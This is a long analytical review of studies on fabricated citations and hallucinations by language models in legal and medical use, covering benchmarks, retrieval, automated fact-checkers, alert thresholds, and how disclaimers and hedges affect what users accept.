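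*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. Many tests check only the first. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines matched the PubMed record in every detail. A small typing error counted as a mismatch, so some of the other citations were usable. But the study did not check whether the correctly cited papers supported the claims, so it treats 49.34% as an upper limit on reliability.

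### Testing the legal tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that the results couldn't influence which questions they chose. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 with a false premise. Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to three commercial RAG tools and to GPT-4 without any documents. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently assessed a sample of 48 and gave the same overall verdict 85.4% of the time.

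In the table, "incomplete" means the tool declined to answer, gave an irrelevant reply, or gave a correct answer without citing sources for its key claims. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
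| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but for Westlaw and Practical Law this was partly because they answered fewer questions. When those two did give a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Practical Law often had no answer because it searched only articles by its own lawyers.

The tools show the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could look for the likely causes of each error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Poor retrieval contributed to only 20% of Westlaw's hallucinations, and reasoning errors to 61%. Westlaw often found suitable documents and then misdescribed them, which a better search engine would not have prevented.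 It cited the Supreme Court decision *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided, and elsewhere it presented a defendant's statement as the court's view.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to include at least one false statement. The questions were designed to be hard, so ordinary use may produce fewer errors. The tools have also changed since 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its product just after the tests.

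### Do the cited pages support medical answers?

SourceCheckup is an automated pipeline that tests medical citations. A language model writes a question from a medical text, and the model being tested answers in two or three sentences with links. The pipeline splits the answer into separate medical statements and checks whether the linked pages confirm each one. According to *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the first report on the method, the pipeline's verdicts agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time.

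Models without web access produced working links only 40% to 70% of the time. A version of GPT-4 with a search engine did not invent links, but nearly half of its answers still contained a statement that its sources didn't support. A later and larger test, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered 800 questions, seven models and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were again not fully supported. Across all the models, the share of answers without full support ranged from 50% to 90%.

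The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of its answers. If a typical answer contained four statements, and each had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, about 76% of answers would contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.7⁴), which is more than the test found. The test can't show how many of the unsupported statements were false. A statement may have come from GPT-4o's training and been true, even though the linked page didn't mention it. A doctor who followed the link couldn't confirm the statement there, whether or not it was true.

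### The same model with and without a search engine

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), an academic benchmark, compared models with web search on and off. The medical questions come from published guidelines, the research questions from scientific papers, and many of the legal ones from the set Magesh and colleagues built. Each conversation has three rounds, with follow-up questions from another language model. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim. Software then finds the source, reads the full text where possible and judges the claim. It agreed with human readers on 87.9% of judgements about content.

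A claim fails if the source can't be found or doesn't contain what the model attributed to it. The coding row instead counts answers that use software packages or functions that don't exist.

| Failure rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
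| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

Search removed about two-thirds of Opus's failures on medical guidelines and about a third of GPT-5.2's. Two results got slightly worse, but by too little to mean much. GPT-5.2's legal score varied between 25.7% and 33.5% when only the reasoning setting changed.

The test favours search, because a model without it has to recall both a detail and its source from memory, so 85.6% is not the share of Opus's medical claims that were false. Both models are about a year old, and their successors may do better with or without search.

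On the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted missing or wrong references separately from unsupported content. With search, Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Unsupported content fell proportionally less, especially for GPT-5.2, where it went from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason may be that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they could learn that a paper existed without being able to read it.

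Errors on the tasks with citations also became more common in later rounds. The model receives the whole conversation each time, so an unsupported claim in one answer can become part of the material it uses for the next. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later.

### Tools that search selected medical sources

Some companies sell systems built for clinical questions. The best known is probably OpenEvidence, which promises doctors answers grounded in the latest research, with references (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). In a small study, *Promise or Precaution*, clinicians in six countries tried it on ten common conditions and rated about 88% of searches completely or almost entirely accurate, but the clinicians who gave the ratings also wrote the study.

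*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, based on 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. It compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all three with web search. The 149 physicians who judged the answers saw them in pairs and did not know which system wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Against GPT-5.5, it won 45.0% of the comparisons and lost 14.7%, and the physicians rated the rest about equal.

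This study meas ​ures which answers physicians prefer, which is only indirect evidence about fabrication. In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers without citations and spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison, which left little time to look anything up. All four systems could search, so the study compares two kinds of grounding and does not test grounding against no grounding. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although outside academics agreed the plan and analysed the results. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation.

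Feng and colleagues discuss another study with the opposite result, in which general tools did better on several measures. In that study, 12 physicians from one institution graded answers to questions that users had asked its own ChatGPT system. Each kind of tool therefore did better on questions from its own users. This doesn't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also led on an independent set of questions, though by a smaller margin of 14.1 points. But a hospital would learn more from testing both kinds of tool on its own doctors' questions than from either study's ranking.

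### When retrieval makes answers worse

Kim, Sohn and colleagues also had their experts grade the answers to the 200 questions, with and without the retrieved passages. The grades showed no sign of the improvement expected from retrieval. The experts judged 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62.0% with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The drop for GPT-4o amounts to 12 answers in 200, so chance could account for some of it, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual.

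The retrieved passages seem to have led the models to leave out facts they would otherwise have included. When the search had found the evidence for a necessary fact and GPT-4o cited it, the fact appeared in 66.8% of answers, up from 63.7% without retrieval. When the search had missed the evidence, GPT-4o included the fact in 56.4% of answers, down from 58.1% without retrieval, and Llama in 39.4%, down from 46.7%. A doctor would find these omissions hard to notice, because an answer that leaves out a contraindication can still read well.

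Llama's statements were less often factual when they cited an irrelevant passage (85.3%) than when they cited a relevant one (94.0%). The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o (95.2% compared with 97.1%).

Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried two fixes. The model first wrote out its reasoning about the question, and the software searched with that reasoning instead of the question alone. A filter trained on the experts' judgements then removed passages that looked irrelevant. The improved system beat the conventional one for all nine models they tested, but in a sample of published clinical cases, 36.3% of the passages it cited were still irrelevant. Searching with the model's own reasoning can also fail when that reasoning is wrong. In one child's case the model suspected parvovirus, so the search returned material on parvovirus and missed the actual diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

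### Do stronger models still need documents?

The table shows how many percentage points retrieval added to or subtracted from each model's accuracy. The exam questions come from five medical benchmarks, and the clinical cases were published in the journal *JAMA*.

| Model | Exam questions, conventional | Exam questions, improved | Clinical cases, conventional | Clinical cases, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
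| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Stronger models gained less, and GPT-5.4 did best with no documents. Retrieval can make up for a model's smaller size. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) summarises a urology test in which a model with 8 billion parameters and a urology collection outperformed one with 70 billion and no documents. A model that already knows the material gains little from the retrieved passages, and bad ones can still mislead it.

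Documents help with questions whose answers the training data lacks, which explains most of the disagreement between the studies. Retrieval cut failures by up to two-thirds in *HalluHard*, whose questions require details and sources that the models often couldn't recall. It lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by up to five points on exams and published cases, where most of what the model needed was established medical knowledge. The share of questions whose answers are missing from the training data, m in the earlier formula for the error rate, is low in exams but high among questions about a new guideline, a hospital's own protocol or one patient's drugs. Kim, Sohn and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely include such questions.

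A model that accepts long inputs may not need the search step. A chart with 1,000 notes of 500 tokens each comes to 500,000 tokens, so a model that accepts a million could read all of it, and the software could not overlook the note with the penicillin allergy. This is a good reason to drop retrieval for a single patient's chart if the cost and delay are acceptable. A medical library or a body of case law won't fit, so it still needs retrieval.

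Supplying the whole chart is still a form of grounding, and the model can still use an old drug list instead of a new one, misread a note or add a detail that isn't in the chart. In the German billing-code experiment, GPT-5 coded no more reports correctly with the complete catalogue attached. None of these evaluations directly compared retrieval with supplying everything, so it is unclear how much accuracy a hospital would gain by switching. The hospital would need precise citations in either case, because "see chart" does not help a pharmacist find the source among 1,000 notes.

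## Can software catch fabrications before a person sees them?

Software can check a discharge summary for fabrications and mark or remove whatever seems doubtful before a pharmacist compares the summary with 1,000 notes. It can send the model the same question again, compare each claim with the patient's record, or use another model to evaluate the text.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

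Software can use disagreement between a model's repeated answers to detect errors as well as to decide when to decline to answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for measuring this disagreement. The formula is meant to detect confabulations, the paper's term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

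The software samples several answers to a question, usually ten in their experiments, and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other, which a language model decides. The software then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), with the sum taken over the groups c

Here P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer to question x falls in group c. If the software doesn't have access to the model's probabilities, it can use each group's share of the sampled answers instead, which works about as well.

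Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each and never uses the same wording twice. If the software treated every wording as a different answer, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, for each question. If it grouped the answers by meaning instead, the entropy could differ from question to question.

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 Paris | 0 |
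| Which mutant protein does the cancer drug sotorasib target? | 6 KRAS G12C (right), 4 KRAS G12D (wrong) | 0.67 |
| When was a little-known woman born? | 10 different dates | 2.30 |

Farquhar and colleagues scored the method by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and entropy without the grouping averaged 0.691. Some false alarms came from the grouping, as when a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others, and the software counted this as a disagreement.

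Semantic entropy misses consistent errors, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0. If a model gives metformin a probability of 0.3 after "discharged on", repeated drafts will disagree about the drug and the entropy will be high. If the probability is 0.99, nearly every draft will list metformin and pass the check. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones. The method also takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer, according to OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the same research group.

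The original tests used models from 2023, and later results are weaker. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), semantic entropy scored between 0.53 and 0.77 on a version of Mistral-7B, depending on the questions, and only 0.57 on biomedical ones. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), plain entropy beat one version of semantic entropy in six of ten comparisons on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Both models are small and older.

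In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested long answers from four 2025 Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. When one fabricated claim directly followed another, its semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower than that of the first fabrication in the run. These follow-on fabrications were also nearly four times as common as the first ones. This fits the way one wrong token makes later false details predictable. The lower entropy gives a detector a weaker signal, but the result doesn't show how many fabrications it would miss, which also depends on the entropy of accurate claims.

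### Comparing each claim with the record

Checking a summary against the patient's chart can catch an error that a model makes every time. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that automates this check. A language model splits the summary into simple claims, such as "The patient was discharged on metformin", and splits the notes in the record in the same way. For each claim, a search picks out up to 50 of the most similar facts from the record, with the date and type of each source note. The language model then compares the claim with those facts and labels it Supported, Not Supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or Not Addressed. In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had intubated a man. According to the notes, they had intubated him for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim Not Supported.

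To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three clinicians labelled each statement. The table gives the results for summaries written by a language model.

| Unit | VeriFact and the clinicians' consensus | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

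Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison favours the software, because its verdicts were checked against the clinicians' consensus, while each clinician's were checked against another clinician's. A consensus contains fewer mistakes than one clinician's verdict, so it is easier to agree with. Also, most statements in the summaries were supported, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with the clinicians most of the time.

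The three clinicians disagreed most about possible fabrications, the statements a checker is meant to find. When at least one of them chose Not Supported, agreement fell to about a third, roughly what would result if one clinician objected each time and the other two agreed with each other. Some of the disagreement is probably about inferences, such as a note that records asthma because the patient has a blue inhaler. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict checks treat such legitimate clinical inferences as fabrications, which would add to a checker's false alarms.

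Splitting the text can also create errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions they had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that the ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot show.

VeriFact treats the record as true, errors included, and doesn't check for omissions. It also works best before a doctor edits the draft, because doctors add things they know from the bedside that no note contains. Chung and colleagues expect these additions to lower agreement on single claims from 88.8% towards 79.2%.

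Catching fabrications is easier when the source is short. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) describes a claim checker for doctors' messages to patients, which a language model had edited to sound more empathetic. The checker only had to compare each edited message with the doctor's original, not with years of notes. It caught 29 of the 32 fabrications that experts had found, and reviewers agreed that 83.6% of the facts it flagged were invented.

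### A second model as judge

In VeriFact's last step, a language model makes the judgement, and the test used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, that had written the summaries. If a note says "metformin held", meaning that the doctors paused the drug, a model that misreads this as "continued" when writing the summary may well misread it again when checking it. Using a different model as the checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

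Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different the mistakes are. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is much the same task as checking a claim against a record. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

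k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for the best single model, and on another set of sentences the best model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%.

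Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings, and models would presumably do better on a plain claim about a drug. But the correlation doesn't seem to be limited to one test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. If a hospital upgrades both the model that writes and the model that checks, the check may therefore become less independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge tended to be wrong on the same items, even with the suppliers' more expensive versions.

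### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker that classifies most sentences correctly can still raise mostly false alarms if fabrications are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of fabricated sentences and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In the GPT-4 notes, 1.47% of sentences contained a fabrication, so 10,000 sentences would include 147 fabricated and 9,853 sound ones. The checker would flag about 132 of the fabricated sentences and 493 of the sound ones, so only 21% of its 625 flags would be correct.

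If π is the share of sentences that are fabricated, r the share of those that the checker catches and f the share of sound sentences that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Because nearly all sentences are sound, f matters far more than r. The table keeps π at 1.47%. Its last two rows use results from *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tested checkers on real reviews of scientific papers.

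| Checker | Fabrications caught | Sound text wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90% | 5% | 21% |
| The same, catching everything | 100% | 5% | 23% |
| The same, with fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 0.3% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned for the task | 100% | 22.1% | 6% |

Most of what a recent model flags can be right, as it was for Opus 4.7. However, the real reviews contained only 20 fabrications. Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them, so its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. A medical record is also a different kind of source from a scientific paper. When Lin and colleagues planted fabrications in reviews, off-the-shelf checking programs did little better than chance at telling which reviews contained them.

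Tests with equal numbers of sound and fabricated items hide the problem. On such a test, 95% of the example checker's flags would be right. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark that pairs each piece of fabricated computer code with a sound version, reports that 93% to 99% of the flags from its six best judges were right. That share might be much lower on ordinary code, where fabrications are rarer.

In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a small medical model to check claims in clinical text from the VeriFact data. About 8% of the claims were Not Supported. Even when the researchers kept only the model's more confident flags, just 29% were right, and these caught only 18% of the unsupported claims. On text with an error rate of 1.47%, about 6% or 7% of the same model's flags would be right.

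The checker in the example would raise about 1.9 flags on a 30-sentence note, 1.5 of them false. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see about 37 flags, of which 8 would be right. If each took a minute to look up, she would spend more than half an hour a day on them, mostly confirming that nothing was wrong. She would have good reason to start dismissing flags unread, which is known as alert fatigue. If she looked properly at only half of them, she would catch about 45% of the fabrications, although the checker flags 90%.

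### Setting the threshold by severity

Most checkers produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise a flag. A flag is worth raising if

p × h > c

where p is the probability that the claim is fabricated, h is the harm if nobody notices and c is the cost of looking it up. Suppose looking it up costs one minute of a doctor's time. If missing a wrong insulin dose is as bad as losing 200 minutes, the software should flag a dose that has even a 0.5% chance of being wrong. If missing a wrong date for an old check-up is only as bad as losing four minutes, it should wait until the chance is 25%.

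A simpler version shows doctors only the flags on certain kinds of claim. If 6 of a note's 30 sentences concern drugs, allergies or diagnoses, showing flags on those alone would reduce false alarms from 1.5 to about 0.3 per note, but errors in the other 24 sentences would go unmarked.

Some systems already account for how serious an error is. *MedVAL* (2025) trains models to grade medical text on four levels of risk. The threshold for human review falls between level 2, which needs minimal oversight, and level 3. *CuraView* (2026) separately scores how well it detects claims that the patient's record directly contradicts, and for those claims it prioritizes catching errors over avoiding false alarms.

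The most serious fabrications may also be the hardest to detect. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, 5 of 6 outright inventions were major errors, compared with 5 of 12 cases in which the software had confused the context, though these numbers are very small. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) reports that models detect a wholly invented sentence least easily and a wrong name or other detail most easily, and that they do worse on summaries than on answers to questions.

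### What to do with a flag

The system can delete the flagged text, rewrite it, hold back the whole document or show the flag to a reviewer. A mistaken flag does different harm in each case.

| Action | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The fabrication is gone | A true statement becomes an omission |
| Regenerate | The new text may be correct or contain another error | A true statement may become false |
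| Hold back | Nobody acts on the fabrication, but nobody gets the rest either | A sound document arrives late |
| Show to a reviewer | The reviewer can correct it | The reviewer loses time |

With the checker in the example, automatic deletion would remove 493 sound sentences along with 132 fabricated ones, and one of the sound sentences might record a penicillin allergy. Holding back every flagged note would be impractical, since about 86% of 30-sentence notes would have at least one flag if flags were independent. Deletion and holding back therefore suit cases where the checker raises very few false alarms, or where a false claim would do much more harm than a missing one.

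*VERGE* (2026) extracts symptoms of bowel cancer from clinical notes and marks each claim as either verified or needing to be regenerated. Before accepting that a patient didn't have a symptom, it searches the note for signs of it. Flagging claims for a reviewer instead leaves the text intact, but how useful this is depends on how people respond to highlighted passages.

### Counting the errors that remain

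Detection scores don't show how many errors remain once a system has acted on its flags, and that count can depend on which checker is used. Liu and colleagues used their checker's scores to train a model to write better summaries, which is a change to the model and not a safeguard around it. The share of unsupported claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured with the same checker. The drop was much smaller when measured with GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, from 11.6% to 6.4%. The improvement was still real, since two researchers who compared 100 pairs of summaries blind found the new version more faithful in 56 cases and the old one in 18.

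In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had people count errors in AI-generated answers. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim that GPT-4.1-mini rejected, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, which produced 1,920 final answers.

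The checker flagged 606 claims in the first round. Reviewers found that 284 of them (47%) were hallucinations and 235 were correct claims flagged by mistake. The rest followed another source or another version of a guideline. The checker also missed different hallucinations from run to run. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations that reviewers eventually confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

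Rewriting fixed most of the hallucinations that the checker caught, but it also introduced errors into 15 of the 75 distinct correct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected. The final answers still contained 49 errors among the claims that the checker rejected, including 17 that the rewriting had introduced.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error and that the system reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold, but the tenfold figure compares 284 claims with 32 answers. The number of hallucinated claims fell from 284 to 49, or nearly sixfold. Both figures also leave out errors that the checker accepted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts found 5 wrong. From this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims, or about 452, were wrong. Adding these to both counts means that errors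 fell by only about a third, from about 736 to about 501. The estimate is rough, and the reduction could be anywhere from about 19% to 62%. The five errors the doctor found were near misses rather than inventions, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

A second judge, GPT-5.4, was more useful for choosing which claims the doctor should check than for deciding which were correct. It also rejected 113 of the 235 correct claims that the first checker had wrongly rejected, so a vote between the two would have left many of the false alarms. But when GPT-5.4 disputed a claim that the first checker had accepted, the doctor found 3 of 11 wrong, compared with 2 of 89 when both models accepted the claim.

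## Do warnings, confidence displays and source links change what users accept?

A flag on a doubtful sentence helps only if the user acts on it, and the same is true of other cues, such as a disclaimer at the bottom of a chat window or a link beside each claim. Researchers have tested many of these cues on people, but they measured different things, and a cue can do well on one measure and badly on another.

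Some researchers ask people how much they trust the system, but a user can say that she distrusts a chatbot and still do what it suggests. Others count how many false answers people recognise, how many true answers they wrongly reject, or how many of their final decisions are right. A user who rejects every answer catches all the false ones but also rejects all the true ones.

### A disclaimer compared with a flag

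Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 10 of them incorrectly, and a user has time to check 20 answers. If every answer carries the line "AI can make mistakes", the line doesn't help her choose which ones to check. If she checks 20 at random, she will find 2 of the 10 wrong answers on average. If the software instead marks 20 answers as doubtful, and 8 of those are wrong, she will find 8 of the 10 by checking the marked answers.

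Of the answers that carry the disclaimer, 10% are wrong, the same as the starting error rate, compared with 40% of those with the selective mark.

Accurate probabilities don't help users choose which answers to check if every answer has the same one. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, labeling all of them "90% sure" is perfectly calibrated. The label might correct the beliefs of users who thought the system was always right, but it would not help them find the 10 wrong answers.

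### The line at the bottom of the screen

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each designed to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback under ChatGPT's name that supported the other. One group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

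The title overstates the evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the warning could be from about 8% to 32%. The warning also had little to prevent, because the students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people in earlier experiments gave to an adviser. Since both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial couldn't show whether changing diagnosis was a mistake.

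Longer warnings can lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults five prepared chatbot conversations about health. One group saw only the usual disclaimer below the conversations. The others first read a series of cards about the risks of AI, with examples of bad answers. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.73 among people who read the cards and 3.13 in the disclaimer group. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI risks in general, and the cards had the largest effect on people who knew little about AI.

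However, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Nobody in the experiment had to accept or reject an answer, so it shows a change in attitudes but not in behaviour. Attitudes can change without behaviour changing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which an intervention lowered people's general trust in AI but did not stop specific false statements from influencing their reasoning.

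Chatbots now seldom add medical disclaimers to their answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) examined models' responses to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for language models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for models that interpret images. The paper recommends bringing disclaimers back, adapted to the clinical context of each answer. The adaptation is probably the important part, since users still couldn't tell which replies to doubt if every reply carried the same disclaimer. If the older models added disclaimers mainly to their riskier answers, though, users have lost a useful signal.

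### The same warning on every answer

Showing the same warning on every answer can still help people who know something about the subject. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate 18 answers to general questions, of which six were true, six contained a minor fabrication and six contained a major one. In one example, the true answer gave a colour as white, the minor fabrication changed it to pale violet, and the major one changed it to neon green and added that space agencies keep it secret. Half the participants saw a warning about possible inaccuracies on every answer, including the true ones.

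| | No warning | Warning on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minor fabrications that people rated inaccurate | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major fabrications that people rated inaccurate | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| Average rating of true answers, out of 5 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

With the warning, people caught about 5.3 of the 12 false answers, compared with 4.4 without it, and they did not become more suspicious of the true ones. But they were no less likely to "like" or share the false answers.

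The warning didn't indicate which answers were false, so people must have used their own knowledge or common sense to spot them. It presumably prompted them to think harder about claims that already looked odd. Nahar and colleagues point out that motivation can't improve detection when people lack sufficient ability or knowledge. For example, a patient who reads a wrong dose for an unfamiliar drug would see nothing odd about it.

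### "I'm not sure, but"

Some systems include expressions of doubt in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 lay people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let all of them search the web. One group worked without AI. The others also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

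| Final answers that were right | No AI | AI without hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Questions the AI got right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

The first-person hedges raised overall accuracy by almost nine points. The impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Neither kind lowered accuracy on questions the AI got right, but people who saw a wrong answer with a hedge still did much worse than people who had no AI.

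First-person hedges affected only part of people's stated trust in the system. Their willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but their beliefs about its competence and honesty hardly changed.

Kim, Liao and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was right. Their exploratory breakdown suggests that hedges could help more if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. In the impersonal group, when the AI was right, 94.8% of people's final answers were right without a hedge and 83.1% with one. When the AI was wrong, 32.8% were right without a hedge and 48.0% with one. A hedge therefore led to about 12 more mistakes per 100 decisions when the AI was right and about 15 fewer when it was wrong.

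If a system is right 90% of the time and hedges at random, every 100 hedges would cause about 10.5 user mistakes and prevent 1.5, compared with giving the same answers unhedged. Hedging only wrong answers would cause no mistakes. The random hedges in the experiment did no overall harm, perhaps because people who saw them accepted right answers without a hedge more often (94.8%) than people who never saw a hedge (88.5%).

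The exact wording of a confidence statement affects how often people rely on an answer, too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". But the rate was 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's", which means nearly the same as "I'm pretty sure it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so part of the difference may be chance.

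People agree on the general order of phrases that express different levels of confidence. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people translated 14 such phrases into probabilities and overall gave higher numbers to the more confident ones. A system can therefore use words to convey rough levels of confidence, provided it has a sound basis for choosing between them.

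### What the model's probabilities contain

A model's probabilities can give some indication of whether its answer is right, but its explanations convey little of this to readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge from the text alone how likely a model's answers were to be right. Some saw the model's ordinary explanations, while others saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded.

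The researchers scored how well people and the models told right answers from wrong ones, using the same scale as the semantic entropy tests. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, not far above chance, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

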